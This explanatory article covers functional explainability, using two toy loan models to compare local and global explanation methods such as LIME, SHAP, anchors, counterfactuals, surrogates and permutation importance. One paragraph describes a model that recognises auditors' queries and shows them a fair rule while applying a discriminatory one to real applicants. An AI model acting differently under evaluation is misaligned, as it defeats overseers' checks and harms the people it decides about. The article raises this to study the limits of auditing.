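# Functional explainability: testing whether a model can give global and local explanations

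## What functional explainability means

Functional explainability is the degree to which people can account for an AI system's individual outputs, its behavior over all its inputs, or both. It is a subject within explainable AI (XAI), a research field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to the people who build, use and inspect them. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, trace the problem back to the expert systems of the 1970s, whose hand-written rules grew so complex that users could no longer follow them. They say interest revived in 2016 because deep neural networks needed explaining, the European Union had passed its General Data Protection Regulation, and companies wanted AI in safety-critical products.

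Researchers usually treat a trained model as a mathematical function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). The input consists of features, the separate facts that the model receives, such as an applicant's income or address in a lender's model. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) also defines a language model as a function, from sequences of tokens (words or fragments of words) to the most probable token.

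### Two loan models

Suppose a lender records whether an applicant has a high income (H), a stable job (J) and a clean record (C), and whether the applicant lives in postcode Z (Z). These four yes-or-no features allow 16 possible applicants.

Model A approves an applicant who has a clean record and either a high income or a stable job. Model B does the same but refuses every low-income applicant from postcode Z. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not":

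A = C ∧ (H ∨ J)

B = C ∧ (H ∨ J) ∧ (H ∨ ¬Z)

Both models refuse all eight applicants without a clean record. The other eight fare as follows.

| High income | Stable job | Postcode Z | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | no | no | approve | approve |
| no | yes | yes | approve | **refuse** |
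| no | yes | no | approve | approve |
| no | no | yes | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse | refuse |

The models differ on one applicant, who has a low income, a stable job and a clean record and lives in postcode Z. Model B's answers for the other fifteen applicants all fit a rule that ignores the postcode, so a tester who missed this one would have no reason to suspect that the model uses the postcode.

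Anyone who has these two rules can read them. Real models often consist of millions of interdependent numbers, or belong to a company that keeps them private, and people call such models black boxes. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not know everything that matters for explaining it. So Model B could be clear to the programmer who wrote it and a black box to the applicant it rejected. An auditor who can submit inputs and see the outputs, but not the internals, has black-box access.

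### Who asks what

A local explanation gives the reason a model produced a particular output for a particular input, which is what an applicant with a refusal letter wants to know. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) gives the example of a loan refused because of a low income. A global explanation describes how the model treats applicants in general, which a regulator is more likely to ask about. In *Axe the X in XAI*, the philosopher Andrés Páez says that local explanations address one prediction and global explanations address the whole function. Local explanations usually consist of scores, rules or altered inputs, while global ones usually consist of a simpler model that imitates the original.

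Zednik considers a lender's risk model much like the two above and groups the people involved with it by role. Bank tellers need to know what to enter and which output to pass on. Examiners need to establish whether the system complies with anti-discrimination law, which requires a global explanation because the law covers every applicant the lender might see. Software engineers need to know which internal variables turn inputs into outputs, which a description of f does not contain. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) describe a similar split for hiring software in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. A rejected candidate wants the reason for one output, while a manager who has to answer for using the rankings may need to know how the system generally uses information about candidates.

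The right amount of detail varies too. Beaudouin and colleagues imagine a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow for a cyclist. The driver needs to be told immediately, and only, that the car has not registered the cyclist. An investigator later needs a record of the whole decision process.

### Where explanations come from

Models A and B are their own explanations. Reading the rule gives the global explanation, and running one applicant through it gives the local one. Small decision trees and short rule lists work the same way, though a tree with thousands of branches may be too large for anyone to follow. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. They give the example of attention, a mechanism that weights different parts of a neural network's input. Some researchers had treated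 those weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that interpretation.

When nobody can read a model, a separate tool can construct an explanation after training. This is called post-hoc explanation, and many of the tools need only black-box access. LIME, a widely used tool, alters the input and records how the output changes, without examining the computation in between. Beaudouin and colleagues treat "post hoc" as another name for "local", which is confusing because post-hoc methods can also produce global explanations. Pratesi and Guidotti's *Global vs Local Explanations* describes the usual way to produce a global one, which is to train a readable model to mimic the unreadable one.

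Users can ask a language model to explain its answer, which they mostly could not do with older systems. The reply, called a self-explanation, is another output of the same function and is not guaranteed to describe how the model arrived at its answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) calls such replies "exoplanations", arguing that they look like explanations but cannot reflect the mechanism behind the output. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models and found that every model's self-explanations helped other models predict how it would answer similar questions. The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because a self-explanation may have no direct tie to the computation and still give information about the model's behaviour.

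### Convincing and correct

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the output. Suppose the lender gives low income as the only reason for refusing the one applicant whom Model B refuses and Model A would approve. Most people would find this explanation plausible, but it is not faithful, because someone with the same income, job and record would get the loan at any other address. The refusal also depended on the applicant's address, which the lender left out.

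The stakes can be higher than in a loan decision. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

They also rule out human opinion as a test of faithfulness. A tool could highlight random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the right answers more and do better at their task, but the highlighting would not show how the model reached any answer. People also accept empty information as long as it has the grammatical form of an explanation, according to a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer, cited in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022).

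A faithful explanation can also describe a bad model. Gilpin and colleagues mention a heat-map over a cancer scan that highlights the name of the hospital. The heat-map accurately shows what the model relies on, but the model is faulty because the hospital's name is not evidence of cancer.

Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness, at least for language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely on this subject, still calls it an open validation problem. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

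### What "functional" adds

"Functional explainability" has no settled meaning, and neither do the two words in it. Beaudouin and colleagues report that some practitioners use "interpretability" for an expert's understanding of the whole system and "explainability" for explaining one decision to a user, while others treat the words as synonyms. Páez calls the use of "explanation" in AI a "conceptual jumble". Gilpin and colleagues use "functional" to describe an explanation's role for its audience, such as helping a developer debug or a court assign responsibility. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) instead contrasts functional explanations, which concern the model's functions, with mechanistic ones, which concern parts such as layers or sub-networks.

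A report from ELSA, a European research network on AI, defines explainability as the degree to which one can give functional reasons globally, locally or both. The definition doesn't specify what makes a functional reason good. On the reading that an auditor can test, f is the standard, and an explanation is good to the extent that it matches what the model does. An explanation of Model B must therefore match the model's output for the sixteenth applicant, and being short or reassuring doesn't make it better.

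"Degree" is an important word in the definition. Offered as a description of Model B, Model A gives the correct output for 15 of the 16 applicants, which is a good score and also misses the only thing a discrimination lawyer would care about. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for graded judgements of this sort, and for asking on which inputs an explanation holds. They doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model, since an explanation approximates and therefore loses information. (Model B is small enough to escape this: its rule is a complete explanation.)

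Taking f as the standard also means ignoring how the model gets from x to f(x). If someone trained a neural network to reproduce Model B's sixteen answers, the network and the rule would share every functional explanation, whatever their internals. Many tests of faithfulness rely on a stronger assumption, stated by Jacovi and Goldberg, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Functional explainability doesn't need that assumption, but it also can't describe the reasoning process.

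### Páez's objection

*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) starts from a distinction that psychologists draw between functional and mechanistic understanding. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has closed (the mechanistic account) and because its owner set it for that hour (the functional one). Functional understanding of a model, which tools like LIME supply, covers the model's purpose and the relation between features and decisions. Páez argues against aiming for no more than that, because it partly means giving up on explaining why the model does what it does, and trusting it like an oracle.

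The oracle metaphor reflects several complaints. Past accuracy does not show that the model has learned patterns that will hold in future data, a problem known as dataset shift. Methods that aim at functional understanding tend to favour explanations that users like, so they oversimplify. Past accuracy alone also cannot settle who is to blame when a decision does harm. Finally, generalisations drawn from experimenting with inputs have a very weak inductive base, and proper what-if reasoning requires knowledge of how the model works. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) later used the same metaphor to argue that a prediction without an explanation leaves only outside reasons for belief, such as the model's track record.

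An auditor, however, may need only to predict the model's behaviour reliably. Anyone who can predict all sixteen of Model B's outputs can tell whether it penalises people from postcode Z. Mayne and colleagues base their test on this idea, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Speith and colleagues analyse understanding as a set of abilities that includes predicting, intervening and designing. Páez comes closer to this view in his later *Axe the X in XAI* than in his 2019 paper. He treats understanding as success in using a system, including making correct what-if inferences, which an experimenter can check from outside. He still denies that local explanations alone provide such understanding, and asks for a simplified global model.

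The reply deals well with the oracle. An oracle's record shows only whether past answers were right, while a functional explanation commits its supplier to outputs on untried inputs, which an auditor can test. Testing against f can also expose oversimplification. Dataset shift is harder to deal with. If a lender's past customers included nobody like the sixteenth applicant, Model A's rule would pass as a perfect explanation of Model B until such a person applied. Even a complete account of f cannot show that the rule will keep predicting who repays. The functional account does identify the postcode as part of the reason for the refusal, but it cannot show whether a programmer wrote the postcode rule or the model learned it from old lending data. A court may well want to know that when assigning blame.

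Testing is also limited when a model behaves differently under examination. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that a model which suppresses a property during evaluation can leave the same behavioural trace as a model without it. Suppose the lender's software could tell an auditor's queries from real applications, and applied Model A's rule to the auditor's queries and Model B's to the real applications. All sixteen test applicants would then get Model A's answers. The software would be using a fifth feature, whether a query came from an auditor, which the auditor would never have varied.

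## What counts as a local explanation

An auditor can check a local explanation against f only if the supplier makes a definite claim about f in it. Four forms are common: a score for each feature, a set of features that is enough to determine the output, a changed input that would have produced a different output, and a rule that covers a stated group of inputs.

We can compare them using two of the lender's applicants. Ana has a high income, an unstable job and a clean record, and Model A approves her. Ben has a low income, a stable job and a clean record, and Model B refuses him. Ben is the only applicant on whom the two models disagree. Both applicants live in postcode Z. Unless stated otherwise, we assume in the figures below that the sixteen possible applicants are equally common, so knowing one feature gives no information about the others.

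### Scores for features

An attribution gives each feature a score for its share in the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which gets its scores by fitting a linear model near the input. The tool makes altered copies of the input x, for example a text with some words deleted, and collects the model's output for each copy z. Each copy gets a weight that shrinks with its distance D from x:

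π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The user chooses the width σ. LIME then picks a few features and finds the linear model g that minimises the weighted error, Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))². The coefficients of g are the scores.

Local explanations can reveal faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. For one post, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header and have nothing to do with atheism or Christianity.

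The scores also depend on the width, even when Ana and Model A stay the same. Suppose the altered copies of Ana are all sixteen applicants, and each changed feature divides a copy's weight by four. The best linear fit then gives her income a score of 0.64, her unstable job −0.16 and her record 0.84. If all sixteen count equally, the scores become 0.25, −0.25 and 0.75, so the job matters as much as the income. As the width shrinks towards zero, the scores approach 1, 0 and 1.

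Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, object that LIME's settings are heuristic, and that as a result its scores may not add up to the model's output. (With the quarter weighting, the linear model gives Ana 0.94, when Model A's output is 1.) Their alternative, SHAP, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features. Let v(S) be the expected output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the rest vary. With F for the full set of features, the score of feature i is

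φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

summed over every set S that leaves out i. The formula amounts to revealing the applicant's features one at a time, noting how much each one moves the expected output, and averaging over every possible order.

Model A approves six of the sixteen applicants, so the expected output is 3/8 before any of Ana's features are known. Her postcode never changes the expectation, so only the six possible orders of revealing the other three features matter. If her income is revealed first, the expectation rises from 3/8 to 1/2, a gain of 1/8. If it comes second, the gain is 1/4, whichever feature came before it. If it comes last, the gain is 1/2. Each position occurs in two of the six orders, so the score for income is the average of the three gains, 7/24. The same procedure gives −1/12 for her job and 5/12 for her record. The three scores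 sum to 5/8, the difference between Ana's output of 1 and the initial 3/8.

Ana's unstable job scores −1/12, although with her income and record, Model A would have approved her either way. The score is negative because an unstable job still lowers the odds of approval in the orders that reveal the job before the income. It does not mean that a stable job would have helped her.

Model B's expected output is 5/16 before any of Ben's features are known and 0 once they all are. His SHAP scores are about −0.32 for income, −0.23 for postcode, +0.06 for job and +0.18 for record, so SHAP does show the postcode's contribution.

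Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores of this additive kind has three properties: the scores add up to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This proof alone does not settle which attribution is right, because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses, the theorem holds only after someone has fixed v, and the choice of v has consequences.

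Suppose every high earner lived in postcode Z and nobody else did. Lundberg and Lee define v so that the unknown features vary as they do among people who share the known ones. Under that definition, Ana's postcode reveals her income, so the two features score 11/96 each even though Model A ignores the postcode. A widely used alternative lets the unknown features vary independently of the known ones, and it gives the postcode zero and income the full 7/24. Both sets of scores are correct Shapley values, but an auditor looking for postcode discrimination would draw opposite conclusions from them.

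### Features that settle the output

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values fix the output whatever values the other features take. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, write the condition as

f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for every z

where the features in S keep the applicant's values and the rest take theirs from any other applicant z. The same idea goes by the name "abductive explanation", according to *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023).

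Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) observe in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that a complete input is always a sufficient reason for itself under this definition. That reason is useless as an explanation, so researchers look for smaller sets of features. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient, and smallest if no other sufficient reason has fewer features.

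Ana's smallest sufficient reason is her income plus her clean record. Four applicants share both, and Model A approves all four. A clean record alone is not sufficient, because Model A refuses people who have one but have neither a high income nor a stable job. Ben's smallest sufficient reason is his low income plus his postcode. Low income alone is not sufficient, so if a lender blames only Ben's income, a single query with his postcode changed can refute that claim.

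Even a readable model's explanation of a decision can include unnecessary conditions. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) describes a small tree that recognises Cattleya orchids. For one plant, the path through the tree tests fragrance, number of leaves, flower size and growth habit, but fragrance and growth habit alone are enough to determine the classification.

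### The nearest different outcome

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input that would have received another output. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a case for a target output y′, they search for the x′ that solves

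min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term pushes the output towards the target, and the second keeps x′ close to the original. In practice they raise λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

The choice of distance d strongly affects which counterfactual is nearest. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that features rarely share a comparable scale, and an example from Wachter and colleagues shows the problem this can cause. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then asked what changes would raise a student's predicted grade to the average. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. Using ordinary squared distance and restricting race to its two recorded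 values, they found that the nearest counterfactual was a white student with a grade average of 5.3 and an exam score of 28.9. A grade average of 5.3 is off the usual American scale, so no real student would match this counterfactual. After they rescaled each feature by its spread in the data, the nearest counterfactual was a white student with a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

For yes-or-no features, Barceló and colleagues measure distance by counting the changes. Ben then has two nearest counterfactuals, each one change away. One is the same man with a high income, and the other is the same man at another address. Both are correct, but the lender could send him only the one about income, and he would have no hint that his address counted.

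Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves someone's race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant to the decision, although one that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on it. They suggest giving people several diverse counterfactuals, chosen partly by which features a person can change.

### A rule with a stated region

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME, criticised it two years later in *Anchors* (2018) because its scores come without any statement of where they apply. In their example, LIME gives "not" a positive score when explaining a sentiment model's prediction for "This movie is not bad". A user might wrongly expect "not" to have the same effect in a sentence containing "not good".

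An anchor is an if-then rule meant to fix this. A rule A that the input satisfies counts as an anchor if

P( f(z) = f(x) given that z satisfies A ) ≥ τ

That probability is the rule's precision, and the rule's coverage is the share of inputs that satisfy it. Ribeiro and colleagues set the precision threshold τ at 0.95 and, among rules that reach it, prefer the one with the most coverage. For a model that predicted which loans on the site Lending Club would go bad, one anchor was a credit score of 649 or less. For middling credit scores, the rule also had to include the loan's size.

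The basic search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. For Ben, "low income" has a precision of 7/8, "postcode Z" 3/4, "stable job" 5/8 and "clean record" 3/8, so the search adds "low income" first. Since 7/8 is below 0.95, the search continues, and adding "postcode Z" brings the precision to 1 with a coverage of 1/4. This rule is Ben's anchor, and it matches his smallest sufficient reason.

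At a threshold of 0.85, though, the search would have stopped at "low income". A threshold of 0.95 isn't safe for every population either. If only one applicant in ten had a stable job, Model B would refuse 97.5% of low-income applicants, and "low income" would pass as an anchor for Ben's refusal. The explanation would then leave out the postcode because few people are in a position to be harmed by it.

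### A region and a classifier

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, offer a definition that covers several of these forms at once. A local explanation of f at x is a pair (Rₓ, gₓ). Rₓ is a region of inputs that contains x, and gₓ is a classifier, normally a simple one, that should match f inside the region. Two quantities describe the pair:

local loss = P( gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′) given that x′ is in Rₓ )

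local mass = P( x′ is in Rₓ )

The loss is the share of the region where the explanation is wrong, and the mass is the share of all inputs the region covers. The explainer's locality is the smallest local mass over all inputs.

An anchor fits the definition directly, since its rule is the region and its classifier is a constant output. A sufficient reason fits the same way and always has zero loss. LIME fits more loosely, since its linear model applies to a neighbourhood that has no explicit boundary. Here are some candidate explanations of why Model B refused Ben.

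| Region | Classifier | Local loss | Local mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben alone | refuse | 0 | 1/16 |
| Low income and postcode Z | refuse | 0 | 1/4 |
| Low income | refuse | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Everyone | refuse | 5/16 | 1 |
| Everyone | Model A's rule | 1/16 | 1 |
| Everyone | Model B's rule | 0 | 1 |

The one-person region has a perfect loss, and any explainer can achieve that for any model by repeating the output it was supposed to explain. At the other extreme, a classifier that matches f everywhere is a replacement for the model. That is fine for Model B, whose rule fits on a line, but a model that needs explaining usually has no such replacement. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore treat mass as something to report alongside the loss, without naming an ideal value. (Small regions also make explanations expensive to check, which matters when the auditor doesn't trust the provider.)

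Model A's rule gets only Ben's case wrong. The definition doesn't require gₓ to agree with f at x itself, so the rule counts as a good local explanation of the decision to refuse Ben, even though it predicts that he would not be refused. An auditor would want to add the requirement that gₓ(x) = f(x).

Shapley values don't fit at all, because it is unclear which region the scores describe or which classifier they imply. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg list this as a limitation of their framework. Model B would also have approved Ana's application, whatever her postcode. Yet her postcode gets a Shapley value of −5/192, about −0.03, because the averaging includes low-income people with stable jobs, for whom postcode matters. The score reflects something true about Model B that her sufficient reason (income plus record, as under Model A) does not, but it doesn't describe how the model treats applicants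 like Ana.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation narrows down what f might do on other inputs, beyond what the output already reveals. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 always narrows this down, because it fixes the output throughout a region. A truly nearest counterfactual does too, because every closer input must share the original output. Ben's counterfactuals are one change away, so the region of closer inputs contains only Ben.

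Weaker versions are uninformative when f could be a decision tree of any depth. If an anchor is right only 95% of the time, its exceptions could be anywhere in the region. Practical counterfactual tools search by trial and error and may miss the nearest case. The user then learns only the output at one more point. SHAP is also uninformative. With continuous features, a person's scores depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with theirs. A randomly drawn input almost never does, so a deep enough tree can produce the same scores while behaving in any way on other people.

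All of these explanations become informative once the recipient knows that the tree's depth is limited. The lender's four yes-or-no features leave little room for such trickery, which is why Ana's −5/192 is informative. Günther and colleagues set a strict standard based on what a recipient can rule out with certainty. They accept that uninformative explanations can still help with debugging, but are much less comfortable with using them in high-risk settings.

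### Several correct answers

Dora has a low income, an unstable job and a blemished record, and Model A refuses her. She has two minimal sufficient reasons. One is her blemished record, because Model A refuses everyone who has one. The other is her low income together with her unstable job, because Model A refuses everyone who has both. Each reason fully and correctly explains why Model A had to refuse her, and the two have no feature in common.

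This problem is much worse in larger models. Audemard and colleagues counted 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons for a decision tree's classification of one image of a handwritten digit. Some pairs of these reasons differed on many pixels.

The obvious way to choose between reasons is by size. Barceló and colleagues prefer the reason with the fewest features because they say it carries more information about the decision. Dora's smallest reason is her record, which also covers half of all applicants, while income and job together cover a quarter. But this reason is poor advice, because if she clears only her record and reapplies, Model A will refuse her again. Her nearest counterfactuals each require two changes, a clean record and either a high income or a stable job.

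Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, join all of a decision's minimal sufficient reasons with "or" and call the result its "complete reason". Every decision has exactly one. Dora's is "no clean record, or a low income and an unstable job". They also restrict the word "because" to decisions with a single minimal sufficient reason. By this rule, Model A approved Ana because of her income and record, and Model B refused Ben because of his income and postcode, but "because" can't be used for Dora's decision, which has two minimal sufficient reasons. A complete reason that lists 482 billion alternatives is no use to anyone, so for such cases Audemard and colleagues propose a summary that separates the features found in every sufficient reason from those found in at least one. For Dora, no feature is in every reason, and every feature except the postcode is in at least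 one.

An attribution removes the need to choose by averaging. Dora's Shapley values are −5/24 for her record and −1/12 each for her income and job. This is a single answer, but it doesn't show that her record alone was enough to get the application rejected. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, doubt that attributions have a clear meaning. Different methods for measuring feature importance give very different results, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. In their view, counterfactuals and anchors are better because it is clear which question each one answers.

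That seems the best available way to choose. Dora needs a counterfactual if she wants to know how to get a loan, and a sufficient reason if she wants to know whether her record alone ruled her out. Comparison with f eliminates wrong explanations, such as blaming Ben's refusal on income alone, but it cannot rank the correct ones without a question to answer. When nobody specifies the question, whoever supplies the explanation chooses. Model B refuses eleven of the sixteen applicants, and each refused applicant has at least one nearest counterfactual that leaves the postcode unchanged, so the lender could explain every refusal correctly without mentioning postcode.

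## What counts as a global explanation

The lender could leave out the postcode because it chose each applicant's explanation separately. A global explanation has to cover all sixteen applicants at once, so an exact one can't avoid the postcode. Most global explanations of real models are not exact, however. They swap the model for a simpler one, or reduce it to a list of features, a score per feature or a set of curves, and each of these loses something an auditor might need. (A language model can also describe its own general behaviour in words, which needs separate tests.)

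### Models that people can read whole

Model B's formula isn't its only exact global explanation. This rule list gives the same sixteen outputs:

1. Refuse anyone without a clean record.
2. Approve anyone left who has a high income.
3. Refuse anyone left who has an unstable job.
4. Refuse anyone left who lives in postcode Z, and approve the rest.

A scorecard that gives 3 points for a clean record, 2 for a high income, 1 for a stable job and 1 for an address outside postcode Z, and approves anyone with at least 5, also counts as a global explanation. Its total is an additive model, in which each feature contributes its own amount regardless of the others. Generalised additive models let each contribution follow a curve. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) notes that they stay readable because they leave out interactions, where one feature's effect depends on another.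 The scorecard's pass mark brings interactions back, because whether a point changes the decision depends on the applicant's other points. Address has the joint lowest weight and doesn't change the decision for most applicants, but Ben has 4 points and would be approved with 5 at another address.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) counts a model as readable only if a person can work through every calculation behind an output in a reasonable time. No type of model passes this test automatically, and Lipton points out that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* sets the limit for a tree at two levels of questions and four leaves (end points), which seems too strict because it would rule out the four-line list above.

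A balanced decision tree with 4,096 leaves applies only 12 tests to each applicant, so anyone can follow the reason for a single decision. But the whole tree has 4,095 tests, too many for anyone to keep in mind, so it fails as a global explanation for a human reader. It is still useful to an auditor, who could use a program to find every test of the postcode.

A linear model with thousands of weights fails for a different reason. Each weight is the exact amount that the output of f changes when one feature rises by one and the others stay fixed. But many small weights can together affect the output more than a few large ones. If ten yes-or-no features have a weight of 1 and two thousand have a weight of 0.01, the ten can add at most 10 to the output and the rest can add 20, so a list of the "top ten" would miss most of what the model can do. Weights also depend on which other features are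 in the model. The textbook chapter *Scope of Interpretability* describes a house-price model in which extra rooms lower the predicted price. This makes sense because floor area stays fixed, so more rooms means smaller rooms.

A lender may not need an unreadable model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that for structured data with meaningful features, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones.

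### Surrogates

A surrogate is a readable model trained to imitate an unreadable one. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes three steps: training the unreadable model, recording its predictions on a dataset, and training a readable model on the same inputs with those predictions, rather than the true outcomes, as the target. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool that answers questions about decision trees, builds its global surrogates this way.

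Suppose the tool may use only two questions to imitate Model B. Its best rule is to approve anyone with a clean record and a high income. This rule matches Model B on 15 of the 16 applicants and wrongly refuses someone with Ben's income, job and record who lives outside postcode Z. The surrogate for Model A has the same fidelity (the share of inputs on which a surrogate agrees with its model), and its one mistake is Ben. The two surrogates give different decisions for two applicants, and neither uses the postcode.

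A surrogate must be simple enough to understand but complex enough to capture the model. *Annexe 3*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, calls this trade-off "seemingly unavoidable".

### Which features matter

A global sufficient reason only names features and does not imitate the model. Bassan and colleagues define it as a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every input, not only for one applicant's. Again, the useful set is the minimal one, and each model has only one minimal set. They show that a feature belongs to this set exactly when changing that feature alone would change the model's output for at least one applicant, which gives a simple way to find the set.

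In Model A, income affects the output for someone with an unstable job and a clean record, job affects it for someone with a low income and a clean record, and record affects it for anyone with a high income. Changing the postcode never changes the output, so the minimal global sufficient reason is income, job and record. In Model B, each of those three features also affects the output for somebody, and the postcode affects it for Ben, so the minimal reason contains all four features.

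This is a strong result for a discrimination audit. If the postcode is missing from the set, it never affects any decision, however unusual the applicant. Bassan and colleagues make the same connection for protected features such as gender, which a model should not use.

But the set doesn't show how the features combine. There are 218 different yes-or-no rules that depend on exactly income, job and record, and one of them approves everyone Model A refuses. For Model B's four features, there are 64,594. The rule itself is a much stronger global explanation, since anyone who has the rule can derive the set but can't derive the rule from the set. The set also doesn't show how often each feature matters, so a feature that decides one application in a million is listed the same way as one that decides half of them.

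### How much they matter

Permutation importance supplies the missing degrees. The idea is to make a feature useless and see how much worse the model gets. SLDS LMU's *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)*, a lecture from LMU Munich, sets out the procedure:

1. Measure the model's error on a dataset with known outcomes.
2. Shuffle one feature's column, so that each person gets somebody else's value.
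3. Measure the error again and subtract the original error.
4. Repeat with new shuffles and average the differences.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide instead of subtracting:

model reliance = error with the feature scrambled / original error

A value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the error, and a value of 1 means that the error doesn't change.

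Model B's scores depend on who actually repays. The table shows the expected increase in Model B's error rate in two situations, one where Model A's rule correctly predicts who will repay and one where Model B's rule does.

| Shuffled feature | Model A's rule is right about repayment | Model B's rule is right about repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Clean record | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| High income | 2/16 | 3/16 |
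| Stable job | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Postcode Z | 0 | 1/16 |

The zero is alarming because Model B refused Ben a loan on the basis of his postcode. If Model A's rule is right, Ben would have repaid, and refusing him is Model B's only mistake. After shuffling, Model B refuses Ben half the time and his counterpart outside postcode Z half the time, so it still makes one mistake on average, and the postcode's model reliance is exactly 1. The score measures how much a feature contributes to *accuracy*, and discriminating against Ben contributes nothing to it. An auditor who cares about f should replace the true outcomes with the model's own original outputs, so that the "error" counts changed decisions. This gives the values in the right-hand column regardless of who repays.

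Fisher and colleagues raise a separate problem, which is that equally accurate models can rely on different features. The ICO lists this as a limitation of permutation importance. It is a limitation for someone studying loan repayment itself, but not for an auditor asking about one particular model. Fisher and colleagues also used this variation between models to study COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting reoffending. They calculated how much any model that imitates COMPAS well could rely on race and sex, and concluded that these and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the imitations relies on them as much as COMPAS does.

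### The direction of the effect

Importance scores don't show whether a feature helps or hurts. Effect plots do, usually with one curve per feature. For a partial dependence plot, the analyst gives everyone in the dataset the same value of feature j, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values:

PD(x_j) = E[ f(x_j, X_rest) ] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ f(x_j, xᵢ,rest)

Model B would approve 1/4 of the sixteen applicants if they all lived in postcode Z, and 3/8 if none did. Model A would approve 3/8 in both cases. Here the plot shows that Model B uses postcode, which permutation importance missed.

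Partial dependence may average over people who do not exist, such as the two-metre-tall person weighing less than 50 kg in the chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, simulated 200 data points in which two features were nearly equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂². A 100-leaf tree trained on these points predicted poorly where one feature was low and the other high, because it had no data there. Averaging in those predictions distorted both partial dependence curves.

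Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), uses small changes around people who do exist:

ALE(x_j) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂x_j given X_j = z ] dz − constant, with z running from the feature's minimum to x_j

The analyst divides the feature's range into intervals. For each person in an interval, the analyst moves only feature j to the interval's upper edge and then to its lower edge, and records the difference in output. The analyst then averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right to get the curve, which the constant centres on zero. In Apley's simulation, the ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola. They also need fewer model evaluations than partial dependence, which needs 25 times as many with 50 grid points. But the analyst has to choose the intervals, and the ICO warns that intervals that are too narrow make the estimates unstable,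 while wide ones hide detail.

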